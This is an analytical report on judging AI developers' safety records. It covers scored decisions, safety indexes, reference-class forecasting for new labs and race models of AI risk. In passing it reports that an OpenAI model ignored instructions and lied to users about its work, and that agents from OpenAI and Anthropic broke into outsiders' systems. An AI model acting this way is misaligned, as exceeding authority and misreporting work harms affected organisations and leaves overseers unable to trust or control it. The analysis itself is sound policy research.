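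OpenAI's own explanation was milder. The company said it had wanted the model to be better at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work the model had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

Shelving GPT-6.1 set OpenAI back, but only modestly. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. If GPT-6.1 would have come out in October, customers got their upgrade 17 to 47 days late. In the meantime they could use GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI had launched two other new models the week before it shelved GPT-6.1. Still, a month's delay mattered because OpenAI and Anthropic were competing for the same business customers, and Anthropic was about to list its shares.

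Self-interest could explain much of this decision. A business that gives an AI agent access to its email and accounts does not want one that ignores instructions and lies about it afterwards. OpenAI was also raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had postponed its own stock market listing until the following year, so another break-in would have come at a very bad time. The safety problem here was nearly the same as the commercial problem, which won't be true of a model that obeys its users perfectly and helps one of them make a weapon.

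The decision gets 1 point for a small loss, doubled to 2 because OpenAI acted before outsiders knew of the danger. The score depends on GPT-6.2 actually being better at staying within its authority. If customers find the same fault in it, the score drops to 0.

Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2026 that Meta had held back a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He was arguing at the time that the industry didn't need to slow down together, so he had a reason to mention it. Without knowing how long the delay lasted or what Meta found, outsiders can't tell whether Meta held the model back for safety or because it wasn't ready.

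### Anthropic and the US government

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use. Anthropic refused and lost the contract, as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recounts. The government told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its sales to military contractors. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge temporarily blocked part of the government's action.

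Within hours of the refusal, OpenAI announced a Pentagon agreement that it said contained similar limits. Anthropic therefore lost ground to a direct rival, and that earns it 2 points. The 0-to-4 rule doesn't cover a government that demands less caution, but a company that resists one deserves at least as much credit as a company that acts before anyone is watching, so another 2 points seems fair. The rule halves the score because the limits have held for less than a year. If they are still in place at the end of February 2027, this will be the first decision in the table to score 4.

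Several facts make the refusal less impressive. It won Anthropic a lot of goodwill, and Claude went to the top of Apple's US app chart that weekend. The ban did not stop the company from listing nine months later at a value of more than $1 trillion. Anthropic's limits also still allowed a good deal of military work. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* cites media reports that the US government used Anthropic's technology in operations in Venezuela and Iran. When reporters pressed Dario Amodei about a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use had not crossed the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

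In April Anthropic gave only a handful of trusted organisations access to its new model, Mythos. The model could find thousands of unknown security flaws in major operating systems and browsers and write programs to exploit them, in some cases for less than $50 a run. Anthropic disclosed this danger itself. It released Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, to the public in June, after giving up about two months of general sales of the strongest model on the market.

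Some limits on releases are not the developer's choice. Days after Fable 5 came out, the US government restricted access to it and to Mythos on national security grounds, then lifted the restrictions on 30 June. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first offered its GPT-5.6 model only to "trusted partners" because the government had asked it to. Both limits score 0 because the companies had little choice, although outsiders could easily mistake them for voluntary caution.

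### Promises dropped, rewritten or missed

In February 2026, the same week as the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic withdrew its best-known safety promise, which was to stop training more capable models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. The promise had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023, and the third version of the policy dropped it. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, told TIME that Anthropic stopping while its competitors raced ahead would not help anyone.

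The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models approached certain danger levels. The reviewers called this moving the goalposts, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

The reviewers' report came out in early July. By the end of September, OpenAI had paused training twice, and Anthropic had paused some of its own training six months after dropping its promise. While that promise was in force, Anthropic never had to stop a training run to keep it. The pauses seem to have depended on the models' behavior and very little on the companies' promises.

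OpenAI had already loosened its safety framework in April 2025. Among other changes, it stopped formally tracking persuasion as a danger and said it would handle that risk through its rules for users. The same month, it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model.

Google and xAI were late with documents they had led people to expect. In 2023, Google promised the White House that it would publish reports on its significant new models, including their safety tests. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a thin report about three weeks later. Google said the release was experimental, but anyone could use the model during those weeks, so the label did not reduce the risk.

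xAI had agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a safety framework by February 2025. It published a draft, said a revised version would follow within three months, and took more than six. Its Grok 4 model came out that July, and the safety report followed six weeks later. xAI does not seem to have explained either delay. In January 2026 it limited Grok's ability to edit photographs of real people, but only after users had produced floods of sexualised images and regulators in several countries had started to investigate.

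A company that publishes a report late may have skipped the tests, or it may have done them and been slow to write them up. Outsiders can't tell which, and a report that arrives after millions of people have started using a model can't help anyone decide whether to release it.

### Scores for promises and paperwork

Three groups of researchers have scored developers systematically. Their numbers look like the base rate this subject lacks, so it matters what they counted.

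*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises made to the White House in 2023 and 2024, which it split into 30 yes-or-no questions. The scores used only what each company had published about itself by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. OpenAI got 83.3%, Anthropic 80.0%, Google 76.7%, Meta 66.7% and Apple, the lowest, 13%. The average was 53%. xAI never signed the commitments.

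A company scores 0 on a question if it does the work but publishes nothing about it, and it can score 1 for doing very little. Anthropic makes no image or audio generators, yet 4 of its 24 points came from full marks for labelling AI-made images and sound. Meta got the point for protecting children because it had partnered with a child-safety charity, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

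The most relevant question for an assessor is whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller developer, met this standard; OpenAI did not, although it ranked first overall.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. Eleven of the 16 scored 0, and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which can't be right, because its company scores average less than 21% even on the most generous reading.) Some companies may protect their weights well but say little about it for security reasons.

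The second study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored 12 safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. This means much of the shortfall isn't due to technical difficulty.

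Stelling and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to vague language. Companies write that they "may consider" a pause, and often don't say who would decide. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audits, and more than half had no executive in charge of risk. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. These gaps matter more now that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though that is very small compared with the revenue from a frontier model.

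This study graded companies' written frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues warn that practice may differ. Anthropic's framework received the highest grade of the 12 in December 2025, and the company removed the pause promise from it two months later.

The *AI Safety Index* is the broadest of the three. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. They set their own weights. The overall grade is the average across the areas, with an A worth 4.0.

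| Company | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |

These grades cover a little more conduct than the other two studies. The latest edition added indicators for military use and for how a company handles serious incidents. But most of the indicators still concern documents, policies and test results, and the institute says it has to assume that official company reports are truthful. The institute is also a campaigning organisation. Companies get credit on one indicator for endorsing a statement against superintelligence that the institute organised in October 2025, and on another for answering the institute's questionnaire, which xAI ignored this time. Because of the cut-off date, OpenAI's grade doesn't reflect the July break-in or the company's response to it.

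All three sets of scores are useful for identifying companies that have made no effort. If a developer hasn't published a framework, outsiders have nothing to hold it to, and a new company should at least match what its rivals already do. Higher scores are much less informative. Anthropic's 80% doesn't mean there is an 80% chance it will keep a promise when keeping it is expensive.

### Whether guardians made the difference

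The two companies with guardians appear to have behaved better. They made eight of the eleven safety choices in the table, including every choice that scores above 0, though Meta's delay is unscored. xAI, which has the weakest safeguards of the five companies, has the worst record.

Five companies is a small sample, though. If guardians had no effect and the ranking were random, the two companies with guardians would still take the top two places one time in ten.

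There is also no public sign that the guardians made any of these decisions. OpenAI's safety and security committee can halt a release, but the company has not said that the committee used this power on GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI writes only that its decisions "may be reviewed" with an internal advisory group and overseen by the committee. The *AI Safety Index* notes that OpenAI's leadership can overrule the advisory group. At Anthropic, changes to the scaling policy were supposed to go to the board in consultation with the Trust, so the Trust either accepted the end of the pause promise or failed to prevent it.

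The founders' beliefs explain part of the pattern. Anthropic held back Claude in 2022, a year before the Trust existed, so the Trust can't have caused that decision. Founders who are already careful may be the ones who set up guardians like the Trust. But the founders' beliefs can't explain the whole pattern, because in 2026 mostly the same people withdrew the promise to pause.

Companies also had different opportunities to be careful. A developer can hold back a model for its hacking ability only if the model is good at hacking, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were early to have such models. Their agents also carried out the best-known break-ins. It's hard to imagine any large company carrying on as if nothing had happened after its agents had attacked strangers, with the press and officials watching. Google, Meta and xAI are not publicly known to have been in the same position, so we can't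 tell what they would have done.

Size affects how much caution costs a company and how much of it outsiders can see. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so they can afford to delay a model more easily than a company that sells little else. They can also do it quietly: Google could stop a training run for a month without anyone outside noticing, whereas OpenAI had to explain its pauses because a victim had already gone public. Some of the difference between the companies may be only in what they disclose.

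Commercial and government pressure sometimes also favored safety. After July, OpenAI had reason to fear lawsuits and regulation as well as another escape, and a pause was a sensible response to all three. Only Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon clearly went against what the government wanted, so it is the hardest decision in the table to explain by outside pressure. Even then, the chief executive and his colleagues made the decision, and there is no sign that a guardian had to insist on it.

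## Estimating how a new AI company will behave

A new company usually hasn't faced the expensive choices that the five existing developers have, so anyone judging it has to rely mostly on how other companies behaved. The assessor should first define the outcome to estimate. Here a company counts as careful if, within a few years of reaching the frontier, it makes at least one choice that scores 2 or more on the 0-to-4 rule. The estimate then takes four steps.

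1. Choose several reference classes that the company belongs to.
2. Take the share of careful companies in each class, or set it by judgement where nobody has measured it.
3. Average these rates, with more weight on the classes most like the company.
4. Adjust the average for evidence about this particular company.

### Inside and outside views

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman joined a group in Israel that was writing a school course on decision-making. He asked everyone how long the work would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the group's curriculum expert, who had just given an estimate much like the others, how long similar groups had taken. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had needed seven to ten years. The group finished eight years later.

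A distinction that Kahneman and Amos Tversky drew between two ways of forecasting explains the mistake. People who take the inside view consider the plan, the team's talent and the obstacles they can foresee, while people who take the outside view look at what happened in similar cases. Founders nearly always take the inside view of their own company, and so does a job applicant who leaves an interview there impressed.

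In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff quotes a 1993 essay by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who concluded that when people use the inside and outside views equally well, the outside view is "much more likely to yield a realistic estimate." Critics complain that people shout "outside view!" to end an argument. Freitas-Groff answers that people should start the discussion with a base rate and then adjust it for the particular case.

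The base rate depends on which class of companies is used. Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati runs, is a start-up, a public benefit corporation, an AI developer and a company with a famous founder. Each of those classes could have a different rate, and no fact about the company determines which one to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and the logician John Venn described it in 1866. A narrow class contains close matches but few of them. For example, "AI developers that former OpenAI leaders started out of concern for safety" has perhaps three members, and only Anthropic has much of a track record. A broad class such as "American companies" has many members, but most of them don't make products that could kill bystanders.

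### Comparison classes for an AI catastrophe

Freitas-Groff faced an extreme version of this problem. He wanted a starting probability that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity or take control of its resources, although nobody has built such a system. He gathered six sets of comparisons:

- species that met a newly arrived, more intelligent species
- other threats that people have said could end humanity
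- the power of governments and corporations over individuals
- earlier inventions
- AI systems so far
- defective products

Depending on how he combined them, the chance of extinction by 2070 came out anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

Much of this spread comes from judgement calls. The class of defective products includes both car recalls and the US standard for acceptable cancer risk, so its rates range from about 2 in 10 billion to 58.5%. The method of averaging also matters. The share of species that die out after a more intelligent one arrives is 6.69% using the ordinary weighted average, but 0.52% using the geometric average, which multiplies the numbers instead of adding them and so gives small ones more influence. He also chose the weights by intuition and describes the whole exercise as rough.

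Sceptics call the likely result "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps citing the comparison that suits it. Freitas-Groff accepts that this happens but thinks the exercise is still useful, because it shows which comparison someone must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. In his example, the more weight people put on what humans did to other animals, the more worried they should be. Likewise, two assessors who disagree about a new AI company may find that one is thinking of DuPont and the other of Anthropic, and they can then argue about which is the better match.

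### Two breakdowns in three companies

Fried and Reiter found three companies with mission guardians, which form the narrowest reference class for a developer that has them. The arrangement broke down at two of the three, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, but three cases are too few to infer that it breaks down two-thirds of the time.

Statisticians deal with this by combining the cases with a prior, which is what someone believed before seeing them. For a rate like this one, a prior works like a set of imaginary earlier cases:

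estimate = (breakdowns seen + breakdowns imagined) ÷ (companies seen + companies imagined).

A uniform prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. It has the same effect as adding two imaginary companies to the data, one of which broke down. The estimate is then (2 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2), or 60%, with a 95% interval from about 19% to 93%.

Someone else may think that unusual ownership structures usually last. If her prior is equivalent to ten earlier cases with two failures, her estimate is (2 + 2) ÷ (3 + 10), or 31%, with an interval from about 10% to 57%. She has seen the same three companies as the first person, but her ten imaginary cases outweigh them, so her estimate mostly reflects her initial belief. Freitas-Groff used a third prior for inventions, equivalent to half a failure in one company.

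| Prior | Estimate after 2 breakdowns in 3 companies | Estimate after 20 breakdowns in 30 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Half a breakdown in 1 company | 63% | 66% |
| Uniform: 1 breakdown in 2 companies | 60% | 66% |
| Sceptical: 2 breakdowns in 10 companies | 31% | 55% |

A record of thirty real companies would bring the three estimates much closer together. No such record exists, so an assessor has to defend the prior itself, which brings back the reference class problem. As Fried and Reiter argue, the Danish industrial foundations that the sceptic might cite rarely face a sharp conflict between mission and profit, though many have controlled companies for decades. A prior nearer the uniform one therefore seems better for a safety mission.

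Freitas-Groff had the same difficulty, with no failures to count because no invention has ever wiped out humanity. Zero extinctions in 81 inventions gives an estimate of 0.5 ÷ 82, or 0.61%, the lowest he reports for this class. A uniform prior would double it to 1.2%. He also calculated that if the true rate were above 5.5%, the chance of seeing no extinctions in 81 inventions would be less than 1%.

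Whether the structure breaks down is also a separate question from whether the company acts carelessly. OpenAI's board crisis counts as a breakdown, but three years later the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra at some cost to itself. Anthropic's arrangement has had no public crisis, yet the company dropped its promise to pause. A company without guardians has no such structure to break. The 60% and 31% figures therefore help predict whether a board will last, but they shouldn't go into an estimate of whether the company will be careful.

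### A starting estimate

The table shows the first three steps for a typical new developer. The last rate comes from counting cases, and the other two are judgements.

| Reference class | Share that are careful | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary companies whose harm is slow and hard to trace | 10% | 40% | 4 points |
| Ordinary companies whose harm people notice quickly | 25% | 20% | 5 points |
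| Existing frontier AI developers | 40% | 40% | 16 points |
| **Starting estimate** | | | **25%** |

Slow and untraceable harm gets a high weight because outsiders threatened by a dangerous model can't see the danger in advance, much as DuPont's neighbours couldn't see C8 in their water. Quickly noticed harm gets some weight because the break-ins of 2026 made news within days or weeks. The frontier developers are the closest match to a new developer in technology and competition, but there are only five. Two of them (40%), OpenAI and Anthropic, have made a choice that scores 2 or more. The uniform prior gives 43%, which is close enough to 40% that the figure doesn't need adjusting.

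Using only the first class would give a starting estimate of 10%, and using only the third would give 40%. Anyone who uses the 25% estimate should report that range with it. The method of averaging matters much less here than it did for Freitas-Groff, because the geometric average of these rates is 21%, which is close to 25%.

Google, Meta and xAI are the closest comparison for a newcomer without guardians, since they have none either. None of the three has a known choice that scores 2, leaving aside Meta's unscored delay. Zero in three gives (0 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2), or 20%, under the uniform prior. Putting 20% in the last row instead of 40% lowers the starting estimate from 25% to 17%. The calculations below keep the 25% because the narrower class has only three members, and each is controlled by one or two very rich founders with other large businesses. Most newcomers don't have such founders.

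### Adjusting for what the company has done

If 25% of 400 new developers are careful, there are 100 careful companies and 300 others. Suppose 45% of the careful companies give up something substantial for safety early on, and 15% of the others do too, perhaps for the publicity. That is 45 companies from each group. For an assessor who knows only that a company made such a sacrifice, the chance that it is careful rises from 25% to 50%.

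The calculation is quicker with odds. A 25% chance is odds of 1 to 3. Careful companies are three times as likely as others to make the sacrifice (45% against 15%), so the odds become 3 to 3, or 50%. The result would be the same with rates of 90% and 30%, because only their ratio matters.

Charter wording is much weaker evidence. Any company can have its lawyers write a sentence about benefiting humanity, so perhaps 60% of careful companies have one and 50% of the rest do. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.2, which moves the odds from 1:3 to 1.2:3 and raises the estimate from 25% to only about 29%.

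Missing evidence can count too, if the company has had a chance to produce it. Suppose half of careful companies publish a safety framework before their first big release, and 30% of the others do. Among the 400 companies, that leaves 50 careful ones and 210 others without a framework, so the chance that a company is careful falls to about 19% if it makes its first big release without one. If a company has never trained a dangerous model, the fact that it hasn't sacrificed profit for safety should hardly lower the estimate.

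### Counting the same sign twice

The most common mistake in this step is to multiply ratios for signs that share a cause. A founder may put safety in the charter, repeat it on the website, mention it at a conference and sign an industry pledge. If each sign has a ratio of 1.2, multiplying all four gives about 2.1, which would raise the estimate from 25% to 41%. But one person may have decided on all four at the same time to create one impression. If the last three add no information, only the first ratio counts, and the estimate rises to 29%.

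Counting the same evidence more than once causes a larger error when the evidence is strong. Suppose a company refuses a lucrative contract. A newspaper reports the refusal, a safety index raises the company's score for it, and a recruiter repeats it to applicants. An assessor who starts at odds of 1 to 3 and multiplies them by three for each report reaches 27 to 3, or 90%, based on a single act.

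Two signs often overlap only partly. Suppose a developer delays a model, which has a ratio of 3, and all its safety researchers stay, which alone would have a ratio of 2. Multiplying the prior odds by both ratios gives an estimate of 67%. But the researchers may have stayed because of the delay, so the assessor should ask how many times as likely they are to stay at a careful company as at a careless one when both have delayed a model. If that ratio is only 1.1, the estimate is 52%.

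A forecaster can also count the same evidence twice when choosing a reference class. Placing a new company among "companies with safety-minded founders" already uses its founder's reputation, so the forecaster can't use that reputation again to adjust the starting estimate.

### Safe Superintelligence

Four young companies, each with a well-known founder and at least a billion dollars, show how little evidence an assessor may have. Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, seven months after he voted to dismiss Sam Altman and then changed his mind. The company sells nothing, and says its business model protects safety from short-term commercial pressure. It plans to raise its systems' capabilities as fast as possible "while making sure our safety always remains ahead", but doesn't explain who would decide that safety had fallen behind or what the company would then do.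 When the company started, thezvi, in *AI #69*, thought that Sutskever had the best of intentions but had told the public nothing meaningful about how he would make the company's systems safe.

Safe Superintelligence's decision to go without products hasn't yet cost it any revenue that an outsider could identify. OpenAI's and Anthropic's products bring in tens of billions of dollars a year, but Safe Superintelligence has no finished system to sell, and investors have paid for its research anyway. Besides safety, the company gives avoiding distraction as a reason for having no products. In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he might change the plan, partly because he now saw value in letting the public use powerful AI.

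SSI also has commercial ties. The chipmaker Nvidia is investing $5 billion in it, according to Evertiq's *Nvidia to invest $5B in startup, accesses its ‘closely guarded research’* (2026), which cites Reuters. The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* reports that the two companies confirmed only a "substantial" sum and that SSI had until then relied mainly on Google's chips. SSI expects to have ten times as much computing power within 12 months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Nvidia said it had seen some of SSI's research before investing, so it knows more about what SSI is building than any official or job applicant does. As both supplier and shareholder, Nvidia gains if the work moves quickly.

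### Thinking Machines Lab

Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines Lab as a public benefit corporation in February 2025. Five months later it raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation, according to The Daily Upside's *Nvidia Partnership Hints at Big Ambitions for Former OpenAI Tech Chief’s Startup*. The investors included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD.

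In June 2026 Murati said that governance "should not hinge on one person" and called for checks and balances, according to Observer's *Mira Murati Unveils Her Startup's A.I. Model in First Interview Since OpenAI* (2026). But The Information reported in 2025 that her vote on the board of her company, Thinking Machines, outweighed those of all the other directors combined. The company hasn't published its voting terms, so outsiders can't tell whether they still apply. If they do, control of Thinking Machines is more concentrated in one person than control of OpenAI ever was.

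Observer also reports that she turned down a $1 billion takeover offer from Meta in mid-2025. Investors valued the company at $12 billion that July, so refusing was no sacrifice. Meta then hired five founding members, and two co-founders went back to OpenAI in January 2026. Nobody has publicly tied these departures to safety, so they aren't much evidence of carelessness, but they show how easily a rival could recruit the staff during a long delay.

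In July 2026 the company released Inkling, an open-weights model that anyone can download and run (Wheatley, 2026, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access*). Open weights let outside researchers look for faults, but the company can't recall the copies if someone finds a dangerous fault, so it has to take any precautions before release. Inkling was well short of the frontier, so there may have been little reason to hold it back.

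### Reflection AI and AMI Labs

Reflection AI, which Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou started after leaving Google DeepMind, also publishes its models' weights. It has raised about $4.6 billion and released its first open model, Beam 1.0, in October 2026, according to *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, a comparison of new laboratories by the forecasting company FutureSearch. Reflection has said that it will test models' capabilities and risks before releasing them. But it rents computing power for $150 million a month from SpaceX, which owns the rival developer xAI, and either side can end the lease with 90 days' notice. If Reflection kept the lease while delaying a release by six months, the rent alone would cost $900 million, about a fifth of the money it has raised. That expense could affect its decision even if no shareholder objected to the delay.

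Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, started AMI Labs in Paris in late 2025. The company raised $1.03 billion the following March and aims to build systems that learn how the physical world works and that are "controllable and safe". LeCun doesn't believe that today's language models will lead to human-level intelligence, and in 2024 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that talk of AI threatening humanity's survival was "complete B.S." Whether or not he is right, a founder who thinks a danger is imaginary is unlikely to give up revenue to prevent it, though he might do so for harms he considers real.

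### What the newcomers disclose

In the table, "undisclosed" means that the company doesn't appear to have made the information public.

| | Safe Superintelligence | Thinking Machines Lab | Reflection AI | AMI Labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Corporation; benefit status undisclosed | Public benefit corporation | Company; benefit status undisclosed | Company; benefit status undisclosed |
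| Founder control | Undisclosed | Murati reportedly outvotes the rest of the board | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Investors | Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, DST Global, Greenoaks | Andreessen Horowitz, Nvidia, AMD, Cisco | Nvidia, Sequoia, Lightspeed and others | Cathay Innovation, Bezos Expeditions and others |
| Stated safety policy | Safety "always remains ahead"; no thresholds given | General promises to prevent misuse and share safety research | General promise to test before release | General aim of controllable systems |
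| Costly safety choice | None identifiable | None known | None known | None known |

Murati and Sutskever probably chose not to have mission guardians, but Fried and Reiter, who are sometimes cited as showing this, don't go that far. They know of no such guardians outside the three companies, and they mention Murati and Sutskever only as people who left OpenAI and started competitors. That implies that neither new company has guardians. Murati's reported control of her board fits this, since independent guardians could hardly overrule her. No public information settles whether Safe Superintelligence has guardians. An assessor who is about to invest or take a job there should ask to see the charter and any voting agreements between shareholders.

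With illustrative ratios, the four companies come out as follows, on the condition that each reaches the frontier.

| Company | Main evidence | Ratio | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Has resisted selling products so far | 1.5 | 33% |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Benefit-corporation status | 1.2 | 29% |
| Reflection AI | A general promise, and a lease that makes delay expensive | 1 | 25% |
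| AMI Labs | The founder dismisses catastrophic risk | 0.6 | 17% |

These estimates range from 17% to 33%, while choosing different reference classes produced estimates from 10% to 40%. The choice of reference class therefore affects the estimate more than public information about the four companies does. A difference as small as 29% versus 25% is not a good reason to choose one company's job offer over another's.

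### Events that should change the estimate

An assessor should write down in advance how far each kind of event would move the estimate. Otherwise it is easy to explain away bad news about a company they have already joined or funded. The table starts from an estimate of 25% for each event, and the ratios are again illustrative.

| Event | Direction | Ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A charter change gives an independent body a veto over releases | Up | 1.5 | 33% |
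| The company gives up benefit-corporation status | Down | 0.5 | 14% |
| It raises a large sum from investors who can't hurry it | Slightly up | 1.1 | 27% |
| It raises a large sum that depends on sales targets or a launch date | Down | 0.8 | 21% |
| Its head of safety and several colleagues leave within a few months | Down | 0.5 | 14% |
| It finds a danger and accepts a substantial loss to deal with it | Up | 3 | 50% |
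| It finds a danger and releases the model unchanged | Sharply down | 0.2 | 6% |

A large funding round is the hardest event to interpret, because the money lets a company survive a delay, but investors who pay a high price expect fast growth. The terms usually matter more than the amount. For example, Nvidia's money gives Safe Superintelligence more time, but less if the deal also commits the company to buying Nvidia's chips on a fixed schedule.

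One researcher leaving for better pay is weak evidence about a company's priorities. A head of safety who gives up unvested shares to leave and publicly explains why is more credible, because the decision cost her money. Where contracts forbid staff to criticise the company, silence after a departure means very little.

Safe Superintelligence may never have a public launch that outsiders can judge. FutureSearch expects news of its progress to come from leaks and independent experts. Outsiders will have to watch who leaves, what its investors disclose and whether it starts to sell something. A long quiet period would not be evidence either way.

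## Whether a new AI developer raises or lowers total risk

A careful company can still raise total risk if its competitors respond by taking more risks. Suppose two bus companies compete on a street where passengers board whichever bus comes first. A third company joins them, and its drivers never speed. The other two now have another bus to beat to every stop, so their drivers go faster, and there may be more accidents even though the new company causes none. A fourth company with reckless drivers would make no difference if its only bus didn't run.

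To judge whether a new AI developer raises or lowers total risk, an assessor has to compare the world with the company to the world without it. The answer depends on how the company behaves, how its rivals react, and whether its models ever get good enough to be dangerous.

### A race between identical teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how rivals react when several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ (mu), with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

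A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team picks the safety level that suits it best, given what the others pick. The simplest case is the one in which nobody knows any team's capability, not even their own. If a team lowers s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains s × e × ε ÷ µ. But with n teams it would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely, which costs it ε ÷ n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

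s = µ ÷ (e × n),

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. Three teams choose 0.33, and the risk is 67%. Each team is now less likely to win, so it has less to lose by skimping.

The risk also depends on what the teams know. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to a race with µ = 2, where capability matters more than before. Enmity is 1 except in the last column.

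| Whose capability a team knows | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0% | 33% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 50% | 67% | 44% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 53% | 67% | 45% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know their own or their rivals' capabilities, because they can then judge when skimping on safety would help them win. A team that knows it is weak can hardly win without skimping. If every team's capability is public, the leader skimps whenever a rival is close behind.

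An extra team can lower the risk only when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. At µ = 5 and enmity 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

### Adding a careful team

All the teams in this model care equally about safety, so the formulas don't cover a newcomer that always takes full precautions, though the same reasoning can. In the table below, a third team joins two that are already racing. µ and enmity are both 1, and no team knows its own capability or the others'.

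| Third team | Safety level of the other two | Third team's chance of winning | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | | 50% |
| Always takes full precautions | 0.48 | 4% | 50% |
| Races like the others | 0.33 | 33% | 67% |

The careful team hardly ever wins, because its precautions lower its score by about half a point. The others skimp slightly more on precautions in response, which almost exactly offsets the reduction in risk from the careful team's rare wins. A careful newcomer clearly raises the risk if it joins a single developer. A lone team has nobody to beat and takes full precautions, but once it has a careful rival, its best choice is a precaution level of 0.82, and the risk of disaster rises from zero to 12%.

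In this model, a careful team can do much good only if it is more capable than its rivals, or if its rivals can adopt its precautions without slowing down. Anthropic's defenders would say that both are true in its case.

This model of the race also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. In 2026, AI models from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems, so a developer can do damage without winning.

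### What later models change

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) added luck to the model, so a higher score makes either of the two states more likely to win but doesn't guarantee it. Each state then gains less by skimping on safety, and both usually take more care. Public knowledge of capabilities also becomes safer than secrecy in many cases, because rivals often learn that they are far apart and stop competing so hard. Public knowledge is still more dangerous than secrecy when a small lead nearly decides the race. If the loser's precautions also affect the risk, both states take less care, because each relies partly on the other's precautions.

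That paper has only two competitors, so it can't show the effect of adding a third. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) varies the number of competitors. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. The sooner it reaches a very advanced system, the better its odds of winning a commercial prize. But a catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out what all of them own, and each laboratory considers only its own share of that loss.

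| Laboratories | Computing power spent on capability | Months to reach the advanced system | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the other levels around it, so they are not forecasts. The change with each added laboratory is more useful. A third laboratory adds 22 percentage points and a fourth adds 6. A fifth adds nothing, because four laboratories already race as fast as the model allows. A newcomer today would be at least the sixth American company near the frontier, so it may add much less pressure than the third did.

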